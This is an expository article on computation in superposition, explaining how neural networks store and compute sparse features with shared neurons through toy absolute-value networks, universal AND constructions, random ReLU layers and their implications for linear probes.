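# Computation in superposition: how features combine through nonlinearities to form circuits

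## Features, superposition and what it means to compute in it

Superposition lets a neural network represent more properties of its input than it has neurons, provided only a few of those properties are present at a time. Computation in superposition is the stronger claim that the network can also calculate with these properties while they share neurons, and can produce more new results than there are neurons producing them. The claim matters mainly to interpretability, the branch of machine learning that tries to recover the algorithm inside a trained network. If one neuron takes part in hundreds of calculations, examining neurons one at a time will reveal little about any of those calculations.

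### Features, neurons and directions

The networks discussed here are stacks of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, adds a constant (the bias) to each sum and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. A neuron is one of these weighted sums together with its bias and nonlinear function. The function is almost always the ReLU, max(0, x), which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The outputs of a layer's d neurons form its activation vector, a point in d-dimensional space.

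A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at some spot in an image or a mention of a dog in a sentence. The term is hard to define more precisely. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions: any function of the input, any property that a person can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. It uses the last, while conceding that it is slightly circular. The lack of a precise definition is a problem for language models, where nobody has a list of the features, but not for proofs and toy experiments, where the researcher chooses them beforehand.

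Elhage and colleagues treat each feature as a direction in activation space. A feature with value x contributes x times its own fixed vector, and the activation vector is the sum of these contributions. An early hint of this structure came from word embeddings, the vectors that language systems assign to words. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is roughly the vector for "queen". Directions are also convenient for the next layer, because each neuron there starts with a weighted sum, and weights that match a feature's direction can pick out that feature. The weights that recover a feature's value form that feature's read-off vector.

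In the simplest case, each feature lies along the axis of a single neuron, which responds only to that feature. Some neurons in vision networks behave this way, but Elhage and colleagues report that this seems rare in large language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Superposition would explain this, because when there are more features than neurons, not every feature can have its own neuron.

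However, neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. If two features each have their own neuron and we rotate both feature directions by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, so the features do not interfere. Evidence for superposition therefore has to come from the directions and from how well one can read the features back.

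### Interference, and why sparsity keeps it small

A layer of 1,000 neurons has room for only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. For any fixed tolerance around 90 degrees, the maximum number of such directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

Two random directions of length 1 in 1,000 dimensions typically have an overlap (dot product) of about 1/√1,000, or 0.03, which is as likely to be negative as positive. Suppose features have such directions and ten of them are active, each with value 1. An eleventh, inactive feature is read off by taking the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction. The result should be 0, but it is the sum of ten small overlaps, which partly cancel, leaving a typical error of √10 × 0.03, or about 0.1. This error is called interference. An active feature reads as 1 with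 a similar error, so a threshold of 0.5 easily separates active features from inactive ones. With 250 active features, the typical error would be 0.5, and the threshold would no longer separate them reliably. Features therefore need to be sparse, meaning that at most s of them are active on any one input, with s far below the number of neurons.

Choosing the directions carefully instead of at random hardly lowers their average overlap. For 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, the root-mean-square overlap is 0.032 if they are random, and a classical inequality that Shi and colleagues restate shows that no arrangement can bring it below 0.030.

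With very few dimensions, the overlaps are much larger. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, arranges five feature directions in a plane as a regular pentagon. When two neighbouring features are active, reading one of them returns 1.31 instead of 1. Two features can also share a single dimension. Shi and colleagues encode them as h = f1 − f2 and decode them as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). This decoder is correct unless both features are active, in which case they cancel and both outputs are zero. If each feature is active independently with probability p, the decoder misses a share p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance. This share is about 5% at p = 0.05 and approaches zero as the features become rarer. The best linear decoder misses half the variance at every p.

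Elhage and colleagues showed that training alone can produce such arrangements. Their toy network compresses a list of features into fewer dimensions with a weight matrix, expands it again with the transpose of that matrix, adds a bias and applies a ReLU to each output. It is trained to reproduce its input, with errors weighted by feature importance. Given five features and two dimensions, the network represented only the two most important features when the features were dense. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it represented four, as two opposed pairs. At 90%, it represented all five, as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the same network does no better by representing more features than it has dimensions, because every overlap adds to the error. When a single feature is active, the ReLU removes negative errors without adding any, and a slightly negative bias pushes small positive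 errors below zero so that the ReLU removes them too.

### From storing features to computing with them

This toy network is trained to reproduce its input. Its ReLUs filter out interference between features, but the network computes no new function of them. Computing means producing a value that was not among the input features, such as whether two of them are both present.

A weighted sum of two binary features x1 and x2 cannot compute their logical AND, even with an added constant. AND is 0 on (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), and 1 on (1,1). If the weighted sum plus constant is 0 on the first three inputs, it is also 0 on (1,1), because its value there equals its value on (1,0) plus its value on (0,1) minus its value on (0,0). A single neuron with a ReLU can compute AND, since ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) is 0 on the first three inputs and 1 on (1,1).

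A layer computes in superposition if it computes more nonlinear functions of its sparse input features than it has nonlinearities. The alternative is to use a separate neuron for each function, but computing the AND of every pair of 100 features this way would take 4,950 neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024), which gave the subject much of its present vocabulary, describes computation in which the number of computed features "can greatly exceed the number of neurons". Its main example is a single layer that computes the AND of every pair of features.

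The count means something only if the results are ready to use. Any function of the input is already "in" the input, in the sense that a powerful enough decoder could work it out. The definition therefore has to limit the decoder, and the natural limit is a linear sum: it adds no nonlinearity of its own, so whatever nonlinear work its output reflects must have happened in the layer's neurons. The toy network of Elhage and colleagues, which has one output ReLU for every feature it reads back, does not pass this test and was not built to. (The same work includes a separate trained network that computes absolute values, which comes closer.)

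A layer can also store many more features than it can compute. Shi and colleagues estimate that storing a set of sparse Boolean features (features that are either 0 or 1) takes roughly the logarithm of their number in dimensions. Adler and Shavit prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that, for a broad class of tasks that includes pairwise logic, computing m′ features takes at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons, which grows far faster than the logarithm.

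### Three meanings of "linearly represented"

Hänni and colleagues distinguish three standards for how accurate the linear reading must be. The standard a result uses determines how useful that result is to the next layer. Here a(x) is the activation vector on input x, and f(x) is a feature that is 0 or 1.

The weakest standard is separability, which requires a direction r such that r·a(x) is always larger when the feature is present than when it is absent. A hyperplane (the analogue of a line in many dimensions) then divides the two groups, but the gap between them can be arbitrarily narrow.

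An epsilon-linear representation is stricter. It requires a read-off vector r, with a constant if necessary, such that |r·a(x) − f(x)| < ε on every allowed input. The reading must be close to 0 or 1, and a single input with a large error violates the condition, even if that input is rare.

Elhage and colleagues' toy network fits a standard that Hänni and colleagues call ReLU-linear. This standard applies a ReLU to the reading of each feature and requires the combined error across all features to be below ε on average over inputs. The averaging allows rare failures. The standard also uses one nonlinearity per feature, which makes it unsuitable for counting the functions a network computes.

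The standards give different results for the two features that share one dimension. If at most one of them is active in any input, h is −1, 0 or 1. The feature f1 is separable, since h exceeds 0.5 exactly when f1 is present. It is also ReLU-linear with no error. But any linear reading of h is off by at least 1/4 on at least one of the three values, because the required outputs 0, 0 and 1 do not lie on a line.

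Separability is also too weak a test of whether a layer has computed anything. The AND of two features is already separable in the layer's inputs, because x1 + x2 exceeds 1.5 only when both features are present. The epsilon-linear standard is stricter, because the best linear estimate of the AND from those inputs, (x1 + x2)/2 − 1/4, is off by 1/4 in all four cases. An error well below 1/4 is therefore a sign that the layer has applied a nonlinearity.

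Hänni and colleagues adopted the epsilon-linear standard because a further layer can combine features that meet it. If the readings r1·a and r2·a are each within ε of their true values, their sum is within 2ε. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so ReLU(r1·a + r2·a − 1) gives the AND to within 2ε, and 1 − ReLU(1 − r1·a − r2·a) gives the OR to within the same bound. The bound doubles with each such step, which is harmless over one layer but a serious problem over many.

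For separable features they argue that composition can fail. Their example is a square of points (u, v), each coordinate running from −1 to 1, with "u is positive" and "v is positive" as the features. Each is separable, but with no gap, since points with u just above and just below zero can be as close together as one likes. They state that no layer of ReLU neurons, however wide, makes the AND of the two separable. As written, that is too strong. The smaller of u and v is positive exactly when both are, and three neurons suffice to compute it:

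min(u, v) = ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) − ReLU(u − v).

Their supporting argument establishes a slightly weaker claim. A layer's output changes gradually as its input moves, while the AND jumps from 0 to 1 between neighbouring points, so no layer can represent this AND epsilon-linearly for any ε below 1/2. This is enough to make the computation fail in a network in superposition, because interference of 0.1 would hide a gap of 0.001 between present and absent.

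The epsilon-linear standard is a choice, and Hänni and colleagues say that later evidence could justify a different one. They also consider only features that are 0 or 1, and say it is an open question whether a significant fraction of features in real networks are sparse.

### Where the hypothesis came from, and what the mathematics of 2026 adds

The idea that a brain or a network might spread a concept over many cells is much older than deep learning. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) describes the "Jennifer Aniston neuron" of neuroscience, which also responded to pictures of her co-star Lisa Kudrow. For artificial networks, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) traces the modern idea to work on embeddings by Arora and colleagues and by Goh. Arora and colleagues found that the vector of an ambiguous word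 such as "tie" is a sum of parts, one near clothing words and another near words for competition records.

Olah and colleagues named the superposition hypothesis in 2020. According to Hänni and colleagues, the original conjecture was already about computation, proposing that networks use the same neurons for several circuits to learn as many circuits as possible. The demonstrations in 2022 dealt mainly with storage, which is easier to isolate in a toy network. Hänni and colleagues returned to computation in 2024, objecting that earlier models either involved almost no computation or did part of it outside superposition.

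The work of 2026 mostly sharpens the account of storage. Ivanitskiy and colleagues study the same compress-and-expand network as Elhage and colleagues, restrict the features to 0 and 1, and ask when the ReLU outputs are positive for exactly the active features. For random inputs and well-spread directions, this works with high probability for up to about d/log m active features, where m is the total number of features. If it must work for every possible input, the limit drops to about √d. The limits differ because overlaps of random sign mostly cancel. In the 1,000-dimensional example, it takes 250 active features to produce a typical error of 0.5, but 16 are enough if their overlaps with an inactive feature all have the same sign. For 50 evenly spread directions in 25 dimensions, their formula guarantees recovery of every set of up to three active features, although the paper also illustrates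 a set of six that the network recovers correctly.

Shi and colleagues organise the theory by type of decoder. A single linear map that recovers every combination of s active features needs a width that grows nearly as s², while sparse optimisation, which searches for the smallest set of features consistent with the activations, needs a width roughly proportional to s. The larger width is more relevant to computation, because the next layer of a network can only compute weighted sums and ReLUs and cannot run a search. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, focus instead on researchers studying the network from outside, who can run a search. They combine guarantees for sparse optimisation with a theory of when a trained classifier recovers the underlying features, and with behavioural tests of whether people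 can interpret the results.

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) draws attention to what passes between layers during computation. Constructions that pass approximate linear values, such as Hänni and colleagues', can emulate circuits of width up to about d^1.5, while those that threshold the values after each stage, such as Adler and Shavit's, can reach nearly d².

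## A trained network that computes absolute values

Elhage and colleagues produced the first trained example of computation with shared neurons in a later experiment. They began by adding a ReLU to the hidden layer of their compress-and-expand network, but this had little effect. Reproducing an input does not require a hidden nonlinearity, and when the hidden neurons had biases, training made the biases positive, which kept the neurons in the range where a ReLU changes nothing. They therefore switched to computing the absolute value of every input feature, which the network cannot do without its hidden ReLUs.

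### The task and its two-neuron solution

Each input feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between −1 and 1, with all values equally likely. Let p be the probability that a feature is active. The network computes

h = ReLU(W₁x), y = ReLU(W₂h + b),

where h is the list of hidden activations and y should equal |x| feature by feature. Training adjusts the two weight matrices independently, whereas the earlier network used one matrix and its transpose. The loss is again the squared error weighted by feature importance.

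A pair of ReLUs gives the absolute value exactly:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

For x = −0.7, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.7. A hidden neuron whose only input is x responds to one sign of x, so a network without superposition uses two neurons for each feature. With a direct connection from input to output, one neuron per feature would be enough, because |x| = 2ReLU(x) − x, but this network has no such connection. When trained with three features and six neurons, the network learned the two-neuron solution, with one neuron for the positive side of each feature and one for the negative side.

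### From one feature per neuron to many

The main experiment had 100 features and only 40 neurons, enough to compute the absolute values of 20 features separately. Each feature was 0.8 times as important as the one before it. Elhage and colleagues trained the network at seven levels of sparsity.

| Probability that a feature is active | Average number active | Neurons after training |
|---|---|---|
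| 1.0 | 100 | Each serves one feature |
| 0.3 | 30 | Each serves one feature |
| 0.1 | 10 | A few are slightly polysemantic |
| 0.03 | 3 | A small number each serve many unimportant features |
| 0.01 | 1 | More neurons are polysemantic |
| 0.003 | 0.3 | The polysemantic neurons serve still more features |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | All are highly polysemantic |

In the middle of this range, the neurons for the most important features mostly represented one feature each, while others represented many. Many neurons had one primary feature with a large weight and several secondary features with small weights. Such a neuron would seem to represent a single feature if one looked only at the inputs that activate it most strongly, because the secondary features appear only among its weaker activations. Elhage and colleagues note that researchers had seen the same pattern in language models, but they call the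 resemblance only suggestive.

### How one neuron suppresses another's false output

To find out how the sharing works, Elhage and colleagues examined a network with only a little superposition. Most of its neurons computed absolute values in the standard way. The exceptions included two pairs of neurons in an arrangement the researchers call asymmetric superposition with inhibition.

Suppose one neuron has to serve the positive side of a feature a and the negative side of a feature b. The even-handed choice is ReLU(a − b), with an output weight of 1 to both results. Then a = 1 produces a false 1 in the output for |b|, and b = −1 produces a false 1 in the output for |a|. In the asymmetric version, the weights into the neuron are 2 and −1/2, and the weights out of it are 1/2 and 2:

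P = ReLU(2a − b/2), which adds P/2 to the output for |a| and 2P to the output for |b|.

If b = −1 and a = 0, then P = 1/2. The output for |b| is correctly 1, but the output for |a| is 1/4 instead of 0. If a = 1 and b = 0, then P = 2. The output for |a| is correct, but the output for |b| is 4 instead of 0.

The squared error of 16 is far worse than the error from leaving b out altogether, but no choice of weights removes the interference in both directions. With incoming weights u and −v and outgoing weights 1/u and 1/v, a unit of a adds u/v to the wrong output and a unit of b adds v/u. The product of these two errors is always 1. The uneven weights make one error small and concentrate the other in a single situation, when a is positive, which a second neuron can detect.

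The second neuron in the pair has a strong negative weight to the output for |b|. Suppose it is Q = ReLU(a), with an output weight of −5. When a = 1 and b = 0, the output for |b| receives 4 − 5 = −1, which its ReLU turns into 0, the correct value. When b = −1 and a = 0, Q is 0 and the output for |b| remains 1. The output is wrong when both features are active. For a = 1 and b = −1, P is 2.5, so the output for |b| receives 5 − 5 = 0 when it should be 1. This error is rare if features are sparse.

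On its own, this pair saves nothing. ReLU(a) and ReLU(−b) would do the same two jobs without any error. Sharing pays only if the inhibiting neuron has a job of its own, and the weights 2 and −1/2 allow this if two shared neurons inhibit each other. For three features a, b and c, take four neurons: ReLU(2a − b/2) and ReLU(−2a + b/2), whose sum is M = |2a − b/2|, and the corresponding pair for a and c, whose sum is N = |2a − c/2|. The outputs are then:

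- for |a|: (M + N)/4
- for |b|: ReLU(2M − 2N)
- for |c|: ReLU(2N − 2M)

If only a is active, with value 1, then M = N = 2 and the outputs are 1, 0 and 0, all correct. If only b is active, with value 1, then M = 1/2 and N = 0, and the outputs are 1/8, 1 and 0. Four neurons approximate three absolute values, which would take six neurons if none were shared. If a and b are both 1, however, the outputs are 0.875, 0 and 1, so the outputs for b and c are swapped.

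### Is sharing better than ignoring the rest?

A network with four neurons could instead compute two of the three absolute values exactly and output a constant for the third. If the three features are equally important, the shared design above does better than this naive solution when the features are sparse enough. Its expected loss is about 6% of the naive solution's at p = 0.01 and about a third of it at p = 0.1, but several times larger when every feature is always active.

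For the trained network with 100 features, Elhage and colleagues do not report this comparison. They note that losses at different sparsities are not comparable, because a sparser input is a different task. That is no obstacle to comparing the network with the naive solution at a single sparsity, though the steep decline in importance would make the result hard to interpret. The top 20 features carry 98.8% of the total importance, so a network that ignored the other 80 would already have eliminated all but 1.2% of the loss that it would incur by outputting constants for everything. The features after the fortieth carry about 0.01%. Whether the network computes more functions than it has neurons therefore has almost no effect on its loss. The evidence for sharing comes from the weights, and the accuracy adds little. (Later work used stricter baselines, including *Compressed Computation is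 (probably) not Computation in Superposition*.)

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, worked out exactly when sharing is worthwhile in a simpler model. Its neurons square their weighted sums instead of applying a ReLU, and it has a single output, which should equal Σ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The network adds up its squared neurons and a constant, and it has D neurons for a larger number of features. Let Wᵢ be the list of weights from feature i into the neurons. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, and with the best constant, the expected loss is

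(k − 1) Σᵢ (|Wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where k is the average of x⁴. The first sum measures how far the network's coefficients are from the correct ones. The second measures the false products xᵢxⱼ that appear when features share neurons. At fixed variance, sparser features have rarer but larger values, which raises k and makes the false products matter less in comparison.

Scherlis and colleagues then ask how the network should divide its D dimensions. They define the capacity of a feature as

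Cᵢ = |Wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)².

A feature's capacity is 1 if its weights are perpendicular to those of every other feature, and is defined as 0 if the network ignores the feature. The capacities add up to at most D. If k is at most 3, the best solution gives a full dimension to each of the D most important features and nothing to the rest. If k is above 3, there is a threshold λ that depends on D and the importances. Features with vᵢ above λ get a full dimension, those below 2λ/(k − 1) get nothing, and those in between share dimensions.

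For the inputs of the absolute value experiment, rescaled to variance 1, k is 9/(5p), so sharing neurons can only be optimal if features are active less than 60% of the time. Features can share if their importances differ by a factor of up to 8.5 at p = 0.1, or about 90 at p = 0.01. The model therefore explains why important features in the absolute value network have their own neurons, and why the range of features that share widens as sparsity rises. Scherlis and colleagues also trained small networks with six features and three neurons and found the same general pattern for squares, ReLUs and GELUs (smoothed ReLUs).

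However, the single output makes this task much easier, because the network never has to separate one feature's contribution from another's. When only one feature is active, even a single neuron can give the right answer, no matter how many features there are. The model explains how training should divide scarce neurons among features, but it does not show a layer producing many separate results.

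### The simulated larger network

Elhage and colleagues hypothesized from their toy models that the networks used in practice are, in some sense, noisily simulating larger, very sparse networks. The imagined larger network has the same features but a neuron for each, so the features don't interfere. In the absolute value experiment, we can write this larger network down with 200 neurons, two for each feature. The 40 trained neurons approximate part of what it does.

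The experiment supports the hypothesis to the extent that ordinary training produced weights that share neurons without being instructed to. Shi and colleagues make a similar point when they count the network among the few trained examples in a literature of hand-built constructions, none of which guarantees that training would find its weights. But the support is narrow, because the simulated network consists of 100 separate circuits, each with one input and one output, and no feature combines with another. A circuit that recognises a dog's head from an ear and a snout has to combine features, which the absolute value task doesn't test.

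The network also has a separate input and output for each feature, so features share only the 40 hidden neurons. In a deep network, a layer would usually receive features that are already in superposition and would have to output its results in superposition too. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reserves the term "computation in superposition" for computing on features that are already in superposition, and uses "compressed computation" for computing with too few neurons and parameters. The absolute value network has too few neurons, but its input features are not in superposition. It also has just one hidden layer, so no later computation has to tolerate its errors. Each of its 100 outputs has its own ReLU, which would not be allowed under Hänni and colleagues' requirement that results be read out linearly.

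Elhage and colleagues list among their open questions whether the absolute value task is "representative of computation in superposition generally, or idiosyncratic", and which kinds of computation superposition allows. Independent researchers replicated many of their paper's other experiments, but none of the replications published alongside it mentions the absolute value experiment.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a later article in the same series, still starts from the hypothesis that models use superposition to represent more circuits. Elhage and colleagues also used the hypothesis to predict that mixture-of-experts models should contain less superposition than ordinary networks. A neuron devoted to a rare feature would be inactive most of the time, and superposition reduces that waste. Mixture-of-experts models already reduce it by running only a few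 blocks of neurons on each input.

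## One layer that computes the AND of every pair of features

Hänni and colleagues built their theory on the universal AND task, which consists entirely of combining pairs of features, something the absolute value network never has to do. A layer receives m features, each 0 or 1, of which at most s are active. It must compute the AND of all m(m − 1)/2 pairs and represent each result epsilon-linearly. All pairs count equally, so a network cannot succeed by computing only a few of them.

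*Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, the online essay that grew into the paper, gives two reasons for choosing ANDs. The first is that many recognisable features seem to be conjunctions. A vision model might detect a car, for example, from wheels at the bottom of the image and windows at the top. The second is that every function of Boolean features is a weighted sum of a constant, the features and their ANDs. The exclusive or (XOR) of x1 and x2, which is 1 when exactly one of them is present, equals x1 + x2 − 2(x1 AND x2). The read-off weights stand in for whatever later part of the network needs a particular AND. The essay does not claim that a real network has an output for every pair.

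### Averaging over random groups of features

Each neuron reads a random group of features, with weight 1 for those in the group, weight 0 for the rest and a bias of −1. Its output is therefore

ReLU(number of active features in its group − 1).

Each neuron outputs 0 if its group contains at most one active feature, 1 if it contains two, and 2 if it contains three. A single neuron's output does not identify which two features are active, so to read the AND of a particular pair, we average the outputs of all the neurons that read both features.

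Suppose three neurons read both feature 1 and feature 2, and their groups are {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {1, 2, 5}. The reading for "1 AND 2" on four different inputs is:

| Active features | Outputs of the three neurons | Average | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2, 1, 1 | 4/3 | 1 |

The three neurons all read features 1 and 2, but each also reads a different third feature. When features 1 and 3 are active, only one neuron responds wrongly, so the average is off by 1/3. If 100 neurons read both 1 and 2, and five of them also read 3, the error would be 0.05. The error is never negative, because additional active features can only raise a neuron's output.

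The layer needs fewer neurons than there are pairs because each neuron contributes to many ANDs. The neuron that reads {1, 2, 3} also contributes to "1 AND 3" and "2 AND 3", and a neuron that reads 50 features contributes to 1,225 ANDs. Someone who examined only that neuron would find that it responds to any two of 50 unrelated features.

### The proof

Let each of the d neurons read each feature with probability p, independently. A pair then shares p²d neurons on average. The expected error depends on how many members of the pair are active:

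- If both are active, every other active feature that a neuron reads adds 1 to its output, so the expected error is at most (s − 2)p.
- If one is active, the neuron's output equals the number of other active features it reads, so the expected error is at most (s − 1)p.
- If neither is active, a neuron responds only if it reads at least two of the other active features, so the expected error is at most about s²p²/2.

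A small p keeps these errors small, but if p is too small, some pairs share no neuron and their ANDs can't be read. Hänni and colleagues choose p = log²m/√d. Each feature then connects to about √d·log²m neurons, each pair shares about log⁴m, and each set of three features shares about log⁶m/√d. One additional active feature causes an error equal to the number shared by three features divided by the number shared by two, which is log²m/√d. This error shrinks as the layer gets wider, while the number of neurons per pair stays the same.

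The reading of every pair has to be accurate on every allowed input, not just on average. When connections are chosen at random, the probability that the number of neurons shared by a given set of features is far from its average falls faster than any power of 1/m. There are fewer than m² pairs and only about m^s allowed inputs, so the probability that any reading fails also goes to zero as m grows. Almost every random choice of connections therefore works, and at least one does.

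For a fixed s, Hänni and colleagues bound the overall error by a constant times log⁴m/√d. The error is therefore below ε if the width d is a large enough constant times log⁸m/ε². This width is polylogarithmic in m, meaning it grows only as a power of log m. The number of ANDs grows as m², so with enough features the layer computes far more ANDs than it has neurons.

This does not contradict Adler and Shavit's lower bound, because universal AND is a single fixed task and their bound applies to networks that must be able to compute any task in a large family, such as the ANDs of any chosen list of pairs.

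### How large m has to be

Suppose the unknown constant in the bound and ε are both 1. With natural logarithms, 1,000 features would take log⁸(1,000), or about 5.2 million neurons, while the naive solution of one neuron per pair takes 499,500. The two need the same number of neurons, about 53 million, at slightly more than 10,000 features, and the construction needs fewer only beyond that point. An error of 1 is useless, though, since it makes 0 indistinguishable from 1. For ε = 0.1, the construction needs fewer neurons only above about 390,000 features.

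However, the eighth power comes from the proof, and the construction can do much better. The separate error cases already give an error of log²m/√d instead of log⁴m/√d, which would reduce the width to about log⁴m/ε². Giving each pair fewer neurons can reduce it further. If p stays constant as m grows, the width needed for a fixed s and ε grows only in proportion to log m.

For example, take 1,000 features with at most three active, 100,000 neurons and p = 0.05. Each pair shares about 250 neurons. When one member of a pair and two other features are active, the reading for that pair is typically 0.10, give or take 0.02. Using standard bounds on rare events, there is about a 98% chance that every error on every allowed input is below 0.3. This layer has a fifth as many neurons as the naive solution. For 10,000 features, the same calculation gives about 130,000 neurons, compared with almost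 50 million for the naive solution.

Real layers can still be too narrow to compute every AND this way. *Computation in Superposition*, an unsigned set of notes on the essay, uses values from work on a small language model: about 500 neurons, 4,000 features and 10 to 20 active features (s). For every pair to share a neuron, p must be above 0.18, but to keep interference small, p must be well below 1/s, which is 0.05 to 0.1, so no value meets both conditions. At p = 0.03, only 36% of pairs share any neuron, so a layer of this size could compute only some of the ANDs this way.

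### Inputs already in superposition

So far each feature has had its own input. If the features are in superposition instead, the input is the sum of the active features' directions. A neuron can still read a random group of features if its weight vector is the sum of their directions. The dot product of this weight vector with the input is the number of active features in the group, plus interference from the overlaps between directions.

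This interference limits the number of features. With 10,000 input dimensions and 10,000 neurons, and ignoring logarithmic factors, p has to be about 1/√10,000, or 0.01, for pairs to share neurons. If there are a million features, each neuron reads 10,000 of them. For each active feature, each of those 10,000 features contributes an error of about 0.01, as likely to be negative as positive, and the errors add up to about √10,000 × 0.01 = 1. This is as large as the difference between one active feature and two, so neurons begin to respond when they should not. In general, d neurons can handle at most about d^1.5 features, so m features need a width of about m^(2/3), the figure in the paper's abstract.

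The corresponding theorem in the main text gives a smaller width, about √m/ε², where m is the number of input features. The derivation in the appendix does not support this width. Hänni and colleagues derive the theorem from a more general result about computing a chosen list of ANDs, in which m is the number of pairs on the list. They apply this result to all the pairs of √m input features, since √m features have about m/2 pairs. With 1,000 features, the square root of the number of pairs (499,500) is about 707, whereas the square root of the number of features is about 32.

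The theorem's conclusion still holds if every input has the same number of active features, because a separate result on random weights in the same appendix allows m to be any fixed power of d. The m^(2/3) figure still matters because it is also the limit for the error-correcting layers that Hänni and colleagues use to connect many layers in sequence.

A layer that computes every AND is a poor first step in a longer computation. From d features, it produces about d²/2 new ones, more than the d^1.5 that the next layer can accept. A network with several layers can therefore compute only some of the ANDs. In the essay's construction, each pair whose AND is computed gets its own small random set of neurons, and each feature connects to the sets for all the pairs it belongs to. Features that never need to be combined then share few neurons, and each neuron receives input from fewer features.

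Ignoring logarithmic factors, this yields about one AND per weight, so a layer with 1,000 input dimensions and 1,000 neurons could compute about a million chosen ANDs. Adler and Shavit reach a similar count with their own construction, which computes m′ chosen ANDs using on the order of √m′ log m′ neurons.

Features that belong to very many pairs need separate treatment, because their sets of neurons would together cover most of the layer. Hänni and colleagues divide the list of pairs into groups. Within each group, they give each of the features with the most pairs its own block of neurons and connect that feature's partners to random neurons inside the block.

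### Layers with random weights

The construction uses weights of exactly 0 and 1, which training is unlikely to produce. Hänni and colleagues therefore also consider an untrained layer with no biases and with weights drawn independently from a normal distribution. They prove that such a layer already represents the AND of every pair, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√d.

The AND of two features is read from two groups of neurons, those whose weights for the two features have the same sign and those whose weights have opposite signs. Subtracting the second group's average output from the first group's and multiplying the difference by a constant gives the reading.

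A simplified case, in which every weight is 1 or −1 with equal probability, shows why this works. If only the two features are active, half of the same-sign neurons receive 2 and the other half −2, so their average output after the ReLU is 1. The opposite-sign neurons all receive 0, so the difference between the averages is 1. If only one of the two features is active, half of the neurons in each group receive 1 and the other half −1, so both averages are 1/2 and the difference is 0. The difference remains 0 on average whatever other features are active, because an inactive feature has no effect on any neuron, so the sign of its weight cannot make one group respond more than the other.

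This cancellation is exact only on average, so the layer needs enough neurons to keep the random errors small. With normally distributed weights and three active features, the typical error is about 7.3/√d, where d is the number of neurons. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 5,300 neurons, whether there are 100 features or 100,000. With ten active features, it takes about 72,000. Keeping even the rarest errors small takes more neurons as the total number of features m grows, but only in proportion to log m.

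The main text states the result for inputs with at most s active features, but the right constant depends on how many are active. In the simplified case, adding a third active feature reduces the difference from 1 to 1/2. With normally distributed weights, a reading that averages 1 when ten features are active averages about 2.8 when only the pair is active. The full theorem in the appendix therefore requires all inputs to have nearly the same length, which holds if the number of active features is fixed. For other inputs, Hänni and colleagues first use a small network to add a random vector that brings every input to a common length, which raises the depth from one layer to three.

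The appendix also proves the result for inputs in superposition, where it removes the d^1.5 limit. Each neuron responds to the whole input vector instead of counting the active features in a particular group, so the errors in reading thousands of individual features no longer accumulate. The number of features can be any fixed power of the width, with an error of about 1/√d if s is fixed.

The idea came from networks whose neurons square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU. Since

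(x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy,

squaring neurons can compute products. About r² of them are enough to make every product of two coordinates of an r-dimensional vector available to a weighted sum. The AND of two features is the product of their two readings, which is itself a weighted sum of such coordinate products. The layer can therefore provide every AND at once, and the only errors come from overlaps between feature directions. For a fixed error, the number of features can grow exponentially with the square root of the number of neurons.

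The essay describes it as surprising that squaring is so much more efficient than the ReLU, and lists the gap as an open problem. The later theorem on random ReLU layers closes much of that gap.

### What random layers imply for probes

Researchers often look for a feature with a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that they fit to detect a property of the input. A successful probe does not prove that the network computed the property in order to use it. For example, if a layer with random weights is wide enough, a probe can find the AND of any two of its input features, even though the layer was not trained to do anything.

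Hänni and colleagues suggest that the same effect could explain why probes detect the XOR of arbitrary pairs of features in language models. They conclude that even a probe direction that explains 80% of the variance may be weak evidence that the model uses the concept. They also warn that sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break activations down into many candidate features, may find some that are by-products no later layer uses.

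Researchers have to intervene on a feature to tell whether the network uses it or only produces it as a by-product. In their survey, Shi and colleagues therefore place a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of evidence. They reserve the top for results in which researchers change the feature and measure how the network's behaviour changes.

If the ANDs are present from the start, training may need only to adjust the next layer's weights to use the helpful ones. Hänni and colleagues take this as a reason to think real networks may well contain something like their construction. But the theorem doesn't show that gradient descent would find or keep such a solution. In the layers that *Compressed Computation* trained on universal AND, every neuron read every feature with one of two weights. This pattern resembles neither the sparse construction nor a layer with normally distributed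 weights.

### ANDs of three or more features

The sparse construction extends to ANDs of n features with two changes. The bias becomes −(n − 1), so a neuron responds only if at least n of its features are active. The connections must also be denser, because any n features must still share enough neurons, and on average they share pⁿd. Hänni and colleagues choose p = log²m/d^(1/n).

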